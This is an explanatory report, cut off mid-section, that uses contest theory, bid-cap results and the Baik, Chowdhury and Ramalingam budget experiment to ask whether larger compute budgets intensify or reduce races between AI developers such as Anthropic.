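# Do larger compute budgets intensify or reduce races between AI developers? What contest theory and experiments show

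## How a race for compute can be described as a contest

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies rivals who spend resources to win a prize and cannot get those resources back. Wars, lawsuits, lobbying campaigns and research races all have this form. Baye and Hoppe (2003) treated lobbying and patent races as versions of one game in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems fit the description fairly well. Their main input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity they use to train and run models. They use much of it for research, hoping to reach the next level of capability before their rivals, and a company that comes second cannot recover the compute it used.

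These companies have far more to spend than they had a year ago. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Do larger compute budgets make the race more intense, or less?

A larger budget could intensify a race or reduce it. A company that could afford one large training run can now afford three, so it can race harder. But a prize that would transform a poor company adds only a little to a rich one, so a rich company may care less about winning. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The effects of conflict budget on the intensity of conflict*, trace both ideas through the earlier literature and report that theory alone does not establish which effect is stronger. It is easiest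 to begin with a model in which neither effect operates, and then see which of its assumptions remove them.

### The Tullock contest and its equilibrium

The standard model goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock. N rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each has a contest budget E, the most it can spend on winning, and chooses a bid b between zero and E. A rival loses its bid whether or not it wins. A rule turns the bids into chances of winning. Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, call this rule a key ingredient because the rivals' incentives depend on it. In the simplest Tullock contest, a rival's chance of winning is its own bid divided by the sum of all bids, as in a raffle where every unit of money buys one ticket.

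Suppose that each rival is risk-neutral, meaning that it judges a gamble by its average result. Write S for the sum of the other rivals' bids. A rival that bids b can then expect

V × b/(b + S) + E − b,

which is its average winnings plus whatever it has left of its budget.

If the rival raises its bid by one small unit, it spends that unit and gains V times the increase in its chance of winning. That chance rises at the rate S/(b + S)², so the rival keeps raising its bid while V × S/(b + S)² is above 1 and stops when it equals 1.

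The rivals are all alike, so we can look for a single bid that is best for each of them when all of them make it. In that case S = (N − 1)b and b + S = Nb. Putting these into the stopping condition gives V(N − 1)b/(N²b²) = 1, and therefore

b = (N − 1)V/N².

This is the equilibrium bid: no rival gains by departing from it, given what the others bid.

With three rivals and a prize of 180, each bids 2 × 180/9 = 40, for a total of 120. Baik and colleagues used the same number of rivals and the same prize in a laboratory experiment. Each rival has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth 60 on average, so after spending 40 it gains 20 on average. If the others stayed at 40, a rival would gain less by changing its bid, averaging 19.2 with a bid of 50 and 19.1 with a bid of 30.

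The three rivals bid 120 in total, but each would have had the same one-in-three chance of winning if they had all bid 1. Such low bids are not stable on their own, because a rival facing two bids of 1 does best by bidding about 17, which wins the prize roughly nine times in ten.

### Why a larger budget changes nothing in the baseline

The budget E enters the expected payoff as a constant, so it cancels out when a rival compares a bid of 40 with a bid of 41. The equilibrium bid therefore depends on the number of rivals and the size of the prize, but not on the budget. Rivals will bid 40 whether each has a budget of 90, 180 or 540, and they keep the rest.

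The same holds if only one rival gets richer. As long as every budget is above 40, the richer rival has no reason to bid more, so the others have no reason to change their bids. More money does make a difference to a rival with a budget of 30, because it cannot bid 40.

This result is useful for identifying which assumptions to check, but it should not be read as a forecast about AI companies. If larger budgets do change the race, at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong. Perhaps budgets were too small to begin with, the rivals are not risk-neutral, the prize changed at the same time, or unspent resources are worth less to their owner than the model assumes.

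The effect of a change in the prize can easily be mistaken for an effect of the budget. By the formula above, doubling V doubles every bid, so spending stays the same share of the prize. Investors often give a company more money because they now think the prize is larger. Budgets and bids would then rise together even if budgets had no effect on bids.

### How decisive a lead is

A common generalisation of the raffle raises every bid to a power r before dividing by the total of the raised bids. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) describes r as the parameter that modulates the influence of invested resources on the chance of winning. At r = 0, everyone has the same chance of winning, whatever they bid. At r = 1, the contest is the raffle, and when r is very large, the highest bidder is almost certain to win. In this report, decisiveness means how strongly a small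 lead in bids raises the chance of winning.

With an exponent of r, the same derivation gives an equilibrium bid of r(N − 1)V/N². For three rivals and a prize of 180, an exponent of 0.5 gives bids of 20, and an exponent of 1.5 gives bids of 60, which add up to the whole prize. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that rivals can expect some gain only while the exponent is below N/(N − 1), which is 1.5 for three rivals. At or above that limit, the contest uses up the prize's full value.

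The budget still does not appear in the formula, but the neutrality result applies only when the budget covers the equilibrium bid, which is higher in a more decisive contest. A budget of 50 covers a bid of 40 but not one of 60.

Models of the race between AI developers differ widely in how decisive they assume a lead to be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) replaces bids with arrival dates, so that each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by a fixed factor. With the factor Gan uses, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the commercial prize with a probability of only 55 percent, compared with one third if all three are level. Gan chose the factor so that the model would reproduce an assumed amount of research, so it is illustrative rather than an empirical estimate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two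 players racing to superintelligence, includes the opposite extreme, in which the player with even the smallest advantage in capability becomes certain to win as technological uncertainty approaches zero. How decisive a lead is in practice presumably depends on factors such as whether customers can switch to a model that comes out later.

### Three ways to measure intensity

Race intensity means the total of all bids, which can be measured in money, in compute, or as a share of the prize. The share is known as the rent dissipation rate, which *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) defines as expected total effort divided by the value of the prize. In the example it is 120/180, or two thirds. In the simple Tullock contest with N rivals it is (N − 1)/N, so a fourth rival would lower each bid to 33.75 but raise the total to three quarters of the prize.

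Different measures of racing can give different results for the same company. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic put at least $1.20 billion of compute into training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.93 billion a year later. Spending on these uses rose fivefold, while their share of the company's compute bill rose from about a half to about two thirds. Measuring racing by the share of compute that goes to research, as Gan does, therefore shows a much smaller change than measuring it in dollars. Neither figure gives intensity as a share of the prize, since that would require an estimate of what winning is worth.

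### More money, cheaper compute, more chips

"A larger compute budget" can mean that a developer has more money to spend at the same compute price, that compute has become cheaper, or that the developer already has more chips. The contest model treats these changes differently.

If developers have more money but the price of compute stays the same, only their budget, E, rises. This does not change the equilibrium bid of risk-neutral rivals whose budgets already exceed it.

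For cheaper compute, let c be the price of one unit, and let x be the number of units that a rival buys. Its chance of winning is x divided by all the compute bought, and its cost is cx. The rival now stops buying when V × S/(x + S)² equals c, where S counts the others' units of compute. Solving as before,

x = (N − 1)V/(N²c).

Each rival's spending is the amount of compute it buys multiplied by the price, c. The price cancels, so spending stays at (N − 1)V/N². At a price of 1, each of the three rivals buys 40 units for 40. If the price falls to 0.5, each buys 80 units, again for 40, so race intensity doubles when measured in compute but stays the same when measured in money.

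No rival's odds of winning have improved, but the technology should arrive sooner. How much sooner depends on how strongly research responds to compute. Gan's calibration assumes that the pace of research at a given level of capability grows with the square root of the compute behind it, so doubling the compute would speed up research by about 40 percent. If research responded more strongly than that, cheap compute would matter more.

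Prices may also fall for only one rival, for instance because it designs its own chips. According to *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026), each of two players in equilibrium spends r × p(1 − p) times what is at stake in a given battle, where p is one side's chance of winning. Since p(1 − p) is the same for both, they spend equal amounts even when their costs differ. Suppose the prize is 180 and r = 1. If compute costs both rivals 1 per unit, each spends 45. If the price halves for one of them, both spend 40, but the one with the lower price gets 80 units to the other's 40 and wins two times in three. A cost advantage can therefore speed up a race while reducing total spending. In this example, total compute rises from 90 to 120 units and total spending falls from 90 to 80.

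This assumes that a developer can buy as much compute as it likes at the going price, which is doubtful at the moment. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, expects demand for advanced AI to be "limited principally by the availability of compute". If the supply of chips cannot grow and the three rivals are the only buyers, they still spend 120 between them whatever the price, so the price settles at 120 divided by the number of chips. A larger prize would then raise the price of chips but not the number used in the race. Extra cash in the rivals' accounts would change neither the price nor the number.

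### Budgets that can be kept and budgets that must be used

The baseline also assumes that a rival keeps whatever it does not bid and values it in full, which may be the most important assumption for AI companies. This is reasonable for money in the bank. According to the prospectus, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on that date. The company could still spend that money on something other than the race.

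The Colonel Blotto game is at the opposite extreme. It is a model with military origins in which two players spread limited forces over several battlefields. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) presents a version in which a player's payoff is only the total value of the contests it wins. Forces held in reserve earn nothing, so players have no reason to hold any back. If we apply this to the race with three rivals, and each has a budget of 540, they will bid 1,620 in total for a prize of 180. This is reasonable because they have no other use for the budget.

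Contracts for compute fall somewhere between cash and Colonel Blotto's soldiers. In late September 2026 Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and CNA reports that it must pay about 80 percent of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Mint's *Explained* gives the example of Amazon, with which Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion by April 2036. If it spends less, it owes Amazon the difference. By early November the company's commitments to data centres had reached $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which relays a report in Fortune. Anthropic can keep its money until it signs a contract like the one with Amazon, but after that the money is committed to chips, and leaving them idle saves nothing. It has more freedom under an agreement worth up to $84.5 billion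 with xAI, a rival developer, most of which it can cancel at 90 days' notice.

Even if a company has to use its chips, it can use them for something other than racing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a lab's compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and quotes Anthropic's description of its own compute as "a single, fungible pool". A chip that is training the next model can't serve paying customers at the same time. The opportunity cost of racing is therefore the value of the chip in its best other use.

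To include this in the model, let v be the value of a unit of compute outside the race, as a fraction of what the unit cost. This replaces the price c in the formula above, so each rival bids (N − 1)V/(N²v), or its whole budget if that is smaller. The table gives each rival's bid, again for three rivals and a prize of 180.

| Value of a unit outside the race | Budget of 90 | Budget of 180 | Budget of 540 |
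|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as cash) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 90 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 180 | 400 |
| 0 (worthless) | 90 | 180 | 540 |

A larger budget does not change bids in the top two rows. It raises bids across the entire row only when compute has little value outside the race.

The available evidence, which comes from a single company, suggests that AI developers are in a row near the top. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic's statement that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute available. The article's figures show revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 against $2.38 billion spent on serving customers, or nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of serving compute. This ratio is an average, and the next customer may well be worth less than the typical one, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a chip is worthless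 outside research. If v is above 1, the model gives bids below 40. A developer can also rent out spare chips, as xAI does, though the compute then goes to a competitor.

However, v may be low, and it may fall as the stock of chips grows. Gan reports a warning in the prospectus that the company may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, and chips that are good for training but bad for serving customers would have a low v. In the same paper, each further unit of compute is worth less to customers the more they already have. If that is right, a large enough expansion could satisfy the most valuable demand, push v down and move developers towards the bottom of the table. More compute would then intensify the race even between risk-neutral rivals, although the prize had not changed.

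Whichever row applies, the bids measure how much rivals put into winning, not how dangerous the race is. In an illustrative scenario of Gan's, a rule makes every lab devote 25 percent of its compute to safety research, up from 5 percent. This leads the labs to race harder, raising the share that goes to capability research from 50 to 75 percent, yet the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Both kinds of research can grow at once because the labs in this scenario attach no value to serving customers.

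## When the budget limits what rivals can spend

A larger budget intensifies the race between risk-neutral rivals if they cannot afford the equilibrium bid, and makes no difference if they already can. With three rivals and a prize of 180 again, the equilibrium bid is 40. Suppose each rival has a contest budget of only 10. When all three spend everything, a further unit would add to a rival's expected winnings at a rate of 180 × 20/30², or 4 for every 1 spent, so no rival holds anything back. For any equal budget E the rate is 40/E, which stays above 1 until the budget reaches 40. Total spending therefore rises one for one with the rivals' combined budget, from 30 to 120, and then levels off.

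If investors gave each of these rivals another 30, they would spend all 90 on the race without improving anyone's chance of winning. Each would still want the money, because a rival that was the only one to receive it would raise its chance to two in three.

A small change can also make total spending jump. *A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort* (Klunover and Morgan, 2019) gives an example in which two identical rivals must bid either nothing or at least some minimum amount. If neither bids, each wins with a probability of one half. With a prize of 100, neither rival bids when the minimum is slightly above 50, but when it is slightly below 50, both bid the minimum and together spend nearly as much as the prize is worth. Budgets could produce the same jump. If the smallest useful training programme costs 49, two rivals with budgets of 48 spend nothing, and two rivals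 with budgets of 49 spend 98 in total. Training an advanced AI model presumably has some minimum useful scale, so total spending need not rise as smoothly as it does in the raffle.

### When only the laggard is short of resources

Rivals seldom face the same limit. Suppose that two of them compete in a raffle for a prize of 100, for which the equilibrium bid is 25. The leader has more money than it wants to spend, while the laggard can spend at most b₁, which is less than 25. The laggard spends all of it. As in the baseline, the leader raises its own bid, b₂, until 100 × b₁/(b₁ + b₂)² falls to 1. The two bids then add up to √(100b₁), so the leader's reply is

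b₂ = √(100b₁) − b₁.

| Laggard's limit | Leader's reply | Total spending | Laggard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 20% |
| 9 | 21 | 30 | 30% |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |

When the laggard's limit rises from 4 to 9, it spends 5 more, and so does the leader. The leader's budget and the prize are unchanged, but the contest is closer, so an extra unit of spending does more to raise the leader's chance of winning. Klunover and Morgan draw on an earlier, more general result by Yildirim. In a two-player contest without increasing returns to bidding, the higher bidder's best reply rises with the rival's bid until the two bids are equal. Extra money for the leader, by contrast, changes nothing in any row of the table.

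A government could apply this result by restricting a laggard's access to chips. If that lowered the laggard's limit from 25 to 4, total spending would fall by 30, with 9 of that coming from the unrestricted leader. The leader's chance of winning would rise from 50% to 80%. In this model, a government that favours the leader can use the same policy to protect its lead and make the race less intense.

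The case for such a policy is weaker if there is more than one leader. A rival's best reply rises with the others' combined bid only while its own bid is larger than that total, and when two leaders are equally strong, neither bids more than the others combined. With a prize of 180, all three rivals bid 40 if the laggard can spend 40. If the laggard can spend only 20, the leaders bid about 43.4 each, and if it is shut out, they bid 45 each. Shutting it out therefore lowers total spending from 120 to 90 but slightly raises each leader's spending. Several well-funded companies are competing at the frontier of AI, so the table for two rivals probably exaggerates how much restricting one laggard would reduce the others' spending.

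A restriction that makes chips expensive can reduce the compute in the race as much as a firm limit does, but it reduces spending less. In the first row of the table, a further unit of compute is worth four times its ordinary price to the laggard. Suppose the laggard cannot buy chips legally, but smugglers will sell it any number at that price. It then buys 4 units for 16, and the leader still buys 16 units for 16. Together they use the same 20 units of compute as under a firm limit of 4, but they spend 32 instead of 20.

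People may not respond to a handicap as the model predicts. In *Inequality and competitive effort* (2021), Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues ran two-player Tullock contests in which players had unequal resources, abilities or possible outcomes. Total effort was greatest when abilities were unequal, and disadvantaged players reacted very aggressively to that kind of inequality but not to the others. A policy that leaves a laggard with fewer chips resembles unequal resources, but one that leaves it with worse chips may be closer to unequal abilities. If so, the experiment gives some reason to expect more intense competition. Laboratory subjects differ greatly from AI companies, so this result is more a reason for caution about the model than a prediction.

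The model also covers only a single contest with a fixed prize. In *Fighting against the odds*, Mehlum and Moene (2005) consider power struggles in which the winner gains an advantage in the next struggle. The prize then includes that advantage as well as the immediate gains, and they find that fighting may intensify as the two sides become more unequal, which reverses the pattern in the table. This could apply to AI if a company that leads in one generation of models can use them to build the next one faster. A restriction that widened the gap between rivals might then increase what both sides put into the current round.

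### A common cap when the highest bid wins

*Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) studies an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder always wins and the losers still pay. This is the most decisive kind of contest, unlike a raffle, where even a small bid has some chance of winning. Two risk-neutral lobbyists compete for a political prize, such as a government contract, that one values more than the other. A law caps what each may spend. The cap has the same effect as giving both lobbyists equal budgets, and Che and Gale note that their results also apply to rivals with limited resources.

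Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the stronger lobbyist and 50 to the weaker one. Without a cap, no pair of fixed bids is stable, because the lower bidder would do better by slightly outbidding the other or dropping out. In equilibrium, both therefore bid at random. The stronger lobbyist is equally likely to choose any amount between 0 and 50, so it bids 25 on average. The weaker one bids nothing half of the time and otherwise chooses from the same range, so it bids 12.5 on average. Together they spend an average of 37.5, and the stronger lobbyist wins three times in four.

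Now suppose neither lobbyist may spend more than 24. Both bid 24, for a total of 48. A tie gives the weaker lobbyist a 50% chance at a prize of 50, which is worth 25, so a bid of 24 is just worthwhile. Without the cap, the stronger lobbyist's willingness to bid higher often kept its rival out. The cap prevents those higher bids, so the weaker lobbyist's average bid rises from 12.5 to 24, while the stronger one's falls only from 25 to 24.

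| Common cap | Expected total spending | Stronger lobbyist's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 18.75 | 37.5 | 50% |
| 24 | 48 | 50% |
| 30 | 37.5 | 75% |
| 40 | 37.5 | 75% |
| None | 37.5 | 75% |

Caps between 25 and 50 change the pattern of bids but not the total or the odds. With a cap of 40, the stronger lobbyist bids exactly 40 two times in five and otherwise bids a random amount between 0 and 30, so its average bid is still 25. At a cap of exactly 25 there are several equilibria, with totals from 37.5 to 50. A cap above 50 has no effect, since the weaker lobbyist would never bid more than the prize is worth to it.

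As a common limit rises from zero, spending climbs to almost 50, then drops to 37.5 and stays there. Larger budgets first intensify the contest and then make it less intense, even though both rivals are risk-neutral. The drop happens all at once, when the stronger rival can again bid enough to discourage the weaker one.

This pattern depends on unequal valuations. If the prize were worth 100 to both lobbyists, they would spend 100 in total without a cap, and any cap below 50 would reduce that. The pattern also depends on the contest being highly decisive. In a raffle with valuations of 100 and 50, the rivals bid about 22.2 and 11.1 without a cap. With a cap of 15, the weaker rival raises its bid to 12.4, but the stronger one has to cut its bid to 15, so the total falls from 33.3 to 27.4.

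With more rivals, a wider range of caps can raise total spending. Without a cap, only the two lobbyists with the highest valuations bid in this model, and they spend 37.5 in total. Suppose there is also a third lobbyist, who values the prize at 48, and the cap is 15. A one-in-three chance of the prize is worth 16 to the third lobbyist, which is more than the cap, so all three bid 15 and total spending rises to 45. With only the original two, the same cap would have lowered it to 30.

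Che and Gale suggest that limits on each company's research and development could likewise increase total spending and shorten the expected time to an innovation. An agreement that gave every AI developer the same compute limit could therefore, in principle, speed up the race. This would happen only if the limit brought in a company that had been holding back because a stronger rival could outspend it, and if a small lead in compute were close to decisive.

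Several later works limit how far the result extends. *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions* (Szech, 2015) shows that the result depends on how the contest settles ties. Che and Gale assume that each side is equally likely to win a tie. Two AI developers with identical compute would probably not have equal chances, because one would have better researchers or better data. If the weaker lobbyist won only 30 percent of ties, a tie would be worth 15 to it, and both lobbyists would bid the cap only if the cap was below 15. Their total would then be below 30, less than they spend with no cap.

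Che and Gale also assume that nobody can exceed the cap. Kaplan and Wettstein, in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, let bidders exceed it at a cost, which includes the risk of punishment. They find that such a cap has no effect on total expenditure, according to Che and Gale's summary in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Reply* (2006). Both rivals face the same higher cost, so their relative strength does not change. A compute limit that companies could evade at a cost might therefore leave total spending unchanged in a decisive race.

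Pastine and Pastine (2006), in *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying*, assume that the politician favours one side's position. The cap then always helps the favoured lobbyist, and once it binds, tightening it always reduces total spending. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that a lower cap may raise spending in a given contest but always lowers the spending expected before the contest begins. On this model, a regulator who does not know how much each developer values winning should therefore expect a tighter limit to reduce spending, though it could increase spending in a particular case.

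Some laboratory evidence supports the mechanism. In *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* (2020), an experiment on all-pay auctions between unequal players, bid caps and favourable tie-breaking rules significantly reduced the weaker player's discouragement. Total bids can still fall if the stronger player cuts its bid by more than the weaker one adds.

### Why a more decisive contest can cost less

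If the cap of 24 applied only to the weaker lobbyist, expected spending would be about 21, less than half the 48 that a common cap produces. The stronger lobbyist could guarantee a win by bidding slightly more than 24, so the weaker one would usually stay out.

Che and Gale (1997) show in *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained* that when budgets are limited, a less decisive contest can use up more of the prize than a more decisive one. For example, suppose the leader and laggard from the first table both value the prize at 100, and the laggard can spend at most 4. In the raffle, no bid guarantees the leader a win, and it spends 16 to raise its chance to 80 percent. If the highest bid wins, the leader can guarantee victory by bidding anything above 4, and the two rivals together spend only about 4 on average.

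In this example, expected total spending when the highest bid wins equals the laggard's limit, for any limit up to 100. Limits of 4, 25 and 80 therefore produce totals of 4, 25 and 80, compared with 20, 50 and 50 in the raffle. Spending is lower in this decisive contest than in the raffle until the laggard can spend half the value of the prize, and higher after that. Raising the laggard's limit initially increases spending in both contests, but spending levels off at 50 in the raffle and keeps rising to 100 in the decisive contest. An estimate of how decisive a lead in AI is would therefore be of little use for predicting the intensity of the race without an estimate of how much the laggards can spend.

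According to the same paper, total spending may understate how much of the prize a contest uses up if the bidders have to borrow, presumably because borrowing has costs that do not appear in the bids. This matters for AI developers that finance their data centres with debt, or that can raise their spending limit by going back to investors.

### The paradox of power

So far, the value of the prize has not depended on the rivals' resources. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, asks why poorer or smaller sides in a struggle often improve their position relative to richer ones, when one might expect the strong to grow stronger. His explanation is that the poorer side has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into the conflict. As Baik and colleagues describe the model, each side can divide its budget between production and conflict.

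In a simple version, one side has resources of 120 and the other has 280. Each splits its resources between producing things and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and each side's share of the pool equals its share of the total fighting. Putting another unit into fighting wins a larger share but leaves the pool one unit smaller. In equilibrium both sides put 100 into fighting, which is 83 percent of the poorer side's resources and 36 percent of the richer side's. They produce 20 and 180, and each takes half of the total, or 100, even though the richer side began with more than twice as much.

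The richer side has the resources to fight much harder, but doing so would reduce its own production, which goes into the pool the two sides are fighting over. The poorer side gives up little by fighting, because most of that pool comes from its rival.

A larger budget intensifies this conflict even when neither side has reached its limit. Each side puts a quarter of their combined resources into fighting, so doubling both sides' resources doubles the fighting. If only the richer side gains another 40, each side puts 10 more into fighting. The neutrality result no longer applies because extra resources also enlarge the prize. But total fighting stays at half of all resources.

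Hirshleifer finds an exception to the paradox, in which the richer side gains ground, but only when the conflict is decisive enough. In the simple version, raising each side's fighting to the fourth power before working out the shares makes an extra unit of fighting more effective. An equal fight would now take 160 from each side, more than the poorer side has. The poorer side puts all its 120 into fighting. The richer side puts in about 150 and takes about 71 percent of the pool, slightly more than the 70 percent of resources it started with.

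Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the theory in 24 experiments with 279 subjects, who chose between production and conflict. Baik and colleagues report that the results supported the paradox of power. The experiments also tested whether people would fight as much as the equilibrium predicts or hold back so that the group earned more. The equilibrium predicted behaviour far better, although subjects typically moved some way towards cooperation.

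That movement was stronger when subjects kept the same partner throughout than when they changed partners every round, and stronger in the sixteenth round than over the experiment as a whole. Durham and colleagues consider this consistent with subjects learning to cooperate. A small number of AI developers who watch one another for years are more like fixed partners than strangers, so they may have some room for restraint. But the movement in the experiment was modest, and subjects' behavior remained mostly uncooperative.

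The paradox would apply to AI only if the prize included what developers produce outside the race. In the paradox, the richer side produces for a pool that its rival can claim, whereas a company that uses its chips to serve customers generally keeps the revenue. The comparison fits better if the winner of the race would take over the losers' customers. Revenue that a developer built up now would then add to what its rivals could win later, and a poorer developer with few customers of its own would gain the most from putting nearly all its compute into research.

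## A laboratory test with low, medium and high budgets

In the models so far, a larger budget matters if rivals' budgets had kept them from bidding as much as they wanted, or if it makes the prize bigger. Baik and colleagues designed an experiment to rule out both conditions. Every player had a large enough budget to make the equilibrium bid, and the prize was always 180 tokens. The size of the budget still made a large difference, although the baseline model predicts none.

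### How the experiment worked

Students at the University of East Anglia played a raffle contest in groups of three for 25 rounds. They kept the same two opponents throughout but never learned their identities. Each player received a new budget every round and could bid any part of it. After each round, players saw their own bid, the group's total, whether they had won and how much they had earned.

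The experiment had three versions, or treatments, which differed only in the budget: 90 tokens per round in Low, 180 in Medium and 540 in High. Each student took part in only one treatment, with 90 in Low, 90 in Medium and 87 in High. Members of a group influence one another over the 25 rounds, so the authors count each group as one independent observation, which gives 30 in Low, 30 in Medium and 29 in High.

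Players kept the tokens they did not bid. At the end, the computer picked five rounds at random, and each player received their average earnings from those rounds at three pence per token. Unspent tokens were therefore worth money, and the equilibrium bid was 40 tokens in every treatment.

The budgets also made some players much richer than others. A student who never bid would have taken home £2.70 from the contest in Low, £5.40 in Medium and £16.20 in High. By comparison, winning one of the five paid rounds added £1.08.

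### Bids rose and then fell

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget per round | 90 | 180 | 540 |
| Equilibrium bid | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Mean bid | 46.4 | 69.5 | 45.9 |
| Total bids as a share of the prize | 77% | 116% | 76% |
| Mean bid as a share of the budget | 52% | 39% | 8% |
| Share of bids above 90 | not possible | 29% | 12% |

Doubling the budget from 90 to 180 raised the mean bid by half, but with a budget of 540 the mean was about the same as with 90. With the medium budget of 180, the three players together spent about 209 tokens per round on a prize of 180, so each lost between 9 and 10 tokens on average, whereas in equilibrium each would have gained 20.

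If budgets had no effect, a gap as large as the one between Medium and either other treatment would appear less than once in 10,000 experiments. Low and High did not differ significantly (p = 0.61). The fall from Medium to High has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 14 to 34 tokens, estimated from the spread of the group averages, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

Overbidding, meaning bidding above the risk-neutral equilibrium bid, was statistically significant in Low and Medium. In High, the mean bid was also above the equilibrium of 40, but this could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). The students with the most money may therefore have come closest to the baseline model.

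Bids fell gradually over the 25 rounds in every treatment, but they stayed highest in the medium-budget treatment throughout. A misunderstanding that players cleared up in the first few rounds would not explain this difference.

The authors also ran a regression on individual bids, controlling for the previous round's bids and result and for each student's age, gender and experience of experiments. The estimated gap is smaller, with bids in High only about 10 tokens below those in Medium, less than half the gap in the table. It is smaller because the regression holds the previous round's bids fixed, and the budget had already affected those bids too. Including that earlier effect gives a gap of about 25 tokens, close to the difference between the raw averages.

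### Whether the limit of 90 explains the rise

Part of the increase from Low to Medium could be mechanical, since a player in Low who wanted to bid 120 could bid only 90. If the limit had no other effect, the share of bids at exactly 90 in Low should match the share at 90 or more in Medium, but the shares were 12 percent in Low and 34 percent in Medium.

The size of the gap also suggests that cutting off high bids was not the only cause. Lowering every Medium bid above 90 to 90 would bring the mean down to 46.4 only if those bids had averaged about 170, nearly the whole budget, but Baik and colleagues report only a few bids at 180.

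Players in Low must therefore have bid less even when the limit did not stop them from bidding more. One possible reason is that people judge whether a bid is high by the range allowed, so 60 seems higher when the maximum is 90 than when it is 180. Players also tended to bid slightly more after their opponents had bid more, so limiting the highest bidders could have lowered everyone else's bids a little.

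The instructions that Baik and colleagues gave to players in Low also mistakenly put the budget at 180 instead of 90 at one point. The error probably had little effect, because the formula and worked example that follow use the correct figure, as do the answers to the quiz that players took before starting.

### Separating wealth from spending power

Players in High could bid more than players in Medium, but they were also richer, and either difference could affect bids. Another 90 students took part in a fourth treatment, called Wealth, designed to separate the two effects. They had 180 tokens to bid in each round, as in Medium, and also received a single payment of 360 tokens that they could not bid.

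The single payment of 360 tokens in Wealth was worth as much as the extra 360 tokens per round in High, because the experimenters paid players the average of five rounds rather than the sum. A student who never bid would have earned £16.20 in either Wealth or High. Players in Wealth therefore had the same budget as those in Medium and the same starting wealth as those in High.

The mean bid in Wealth was 46.6 tokens. This was about 23 tokens lower than in Medium, a highly significant difference, but not significantly different from High (p = 0.56). The contest budget was the same in Wealth and Medium, so the reduction of a third is strictly a wealth effect, caused by money that players could not bid.

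Comparing Wealth with High shows the effect of spending power alone. Players in the two treatments were equally rich, but those in High could bid up to 540 tokens instead of 180. Players in High bid 0.8 tokens less on average. With about 30 groups in each treatment, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 tokens to a rise of about 8, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

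The Wealth treatment also shows that seeing the number 180 twice is not enough by itself to produce high bids. In Medium, the budget and the prize were both 180, which might have drawn players towards high bids, perhaps because staking the whole budget to win the same amount felt natural. Players in Wealth saw the same two numbers and bid much less.

The way the experimenters presented the payment may have had its own effect. After every round, players saw a reminder at the top of their results that they had already received 360 tokens, and the same reminder appeared on their record sheets. This kept their wealth in view, but it may also have made some players feel that they had already been paid and had less reason to compete. The experimenters acknowledge that framing may affect decisions and that they could have paid the fee in every round instead. A further treatment with the same reminders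 but a payment of only a few tokens would help separate the effect of the framing from the effect of wealth.

*Resources for Conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2014), an early version of the paper, describes a budget as a constraint when resources are scarce and as wealth when they are abundant. But a budget of 90 constrains only players who overbid, since anyone who wants to bid 40 can do so. The rise from Low to Medium therefore differs from the one in the previous section, where risk-neutral rivals had budgets smaller than the equilibrium bid.

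The authors attribute the wealth effect to risk aversion, since a prize of fixed size adds less to the well-being of someone who is already rich. Their measure of risk attitudes does not support this explanation. Before the contest, each student chose one of six gambles, and those who chose the riskier ones did not bid significantly more or less than the others. The authors suggest that a different measure might have worked better. Their regression also tested only whether cautious students bid differently overall. A better test would be whether extra wealth changed cautious students' bids more than other students' bids.

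### Whether mistakes could explain the results

Some earlier researchers had explained the effect of budgets by mistakes. The usual model is quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. Players in this model do not always choose the best bid, but they choose better bids more often than worse ones, and they take into account that their rivals make mistakes too. In its most common form, the probability of choosing a bid is proportional to

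exp(λ × u),

where u is the bid's expected payoff and λ measures how accurately people choose. At λ = 0 they bid at random, and as λ grows they approach the ordinary equilibrium.

Suppose both opponents bid 40, so the best reply is also 40. Mistakes tend to raise the average bid when there is more room to err above 40 than below it.

| Bid | Average gain or loss | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
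| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 40 | 20 | none |
| 90 | 5 | 15 |
| 180 | −55 | 75 |
| 540 | −383 | 403 |

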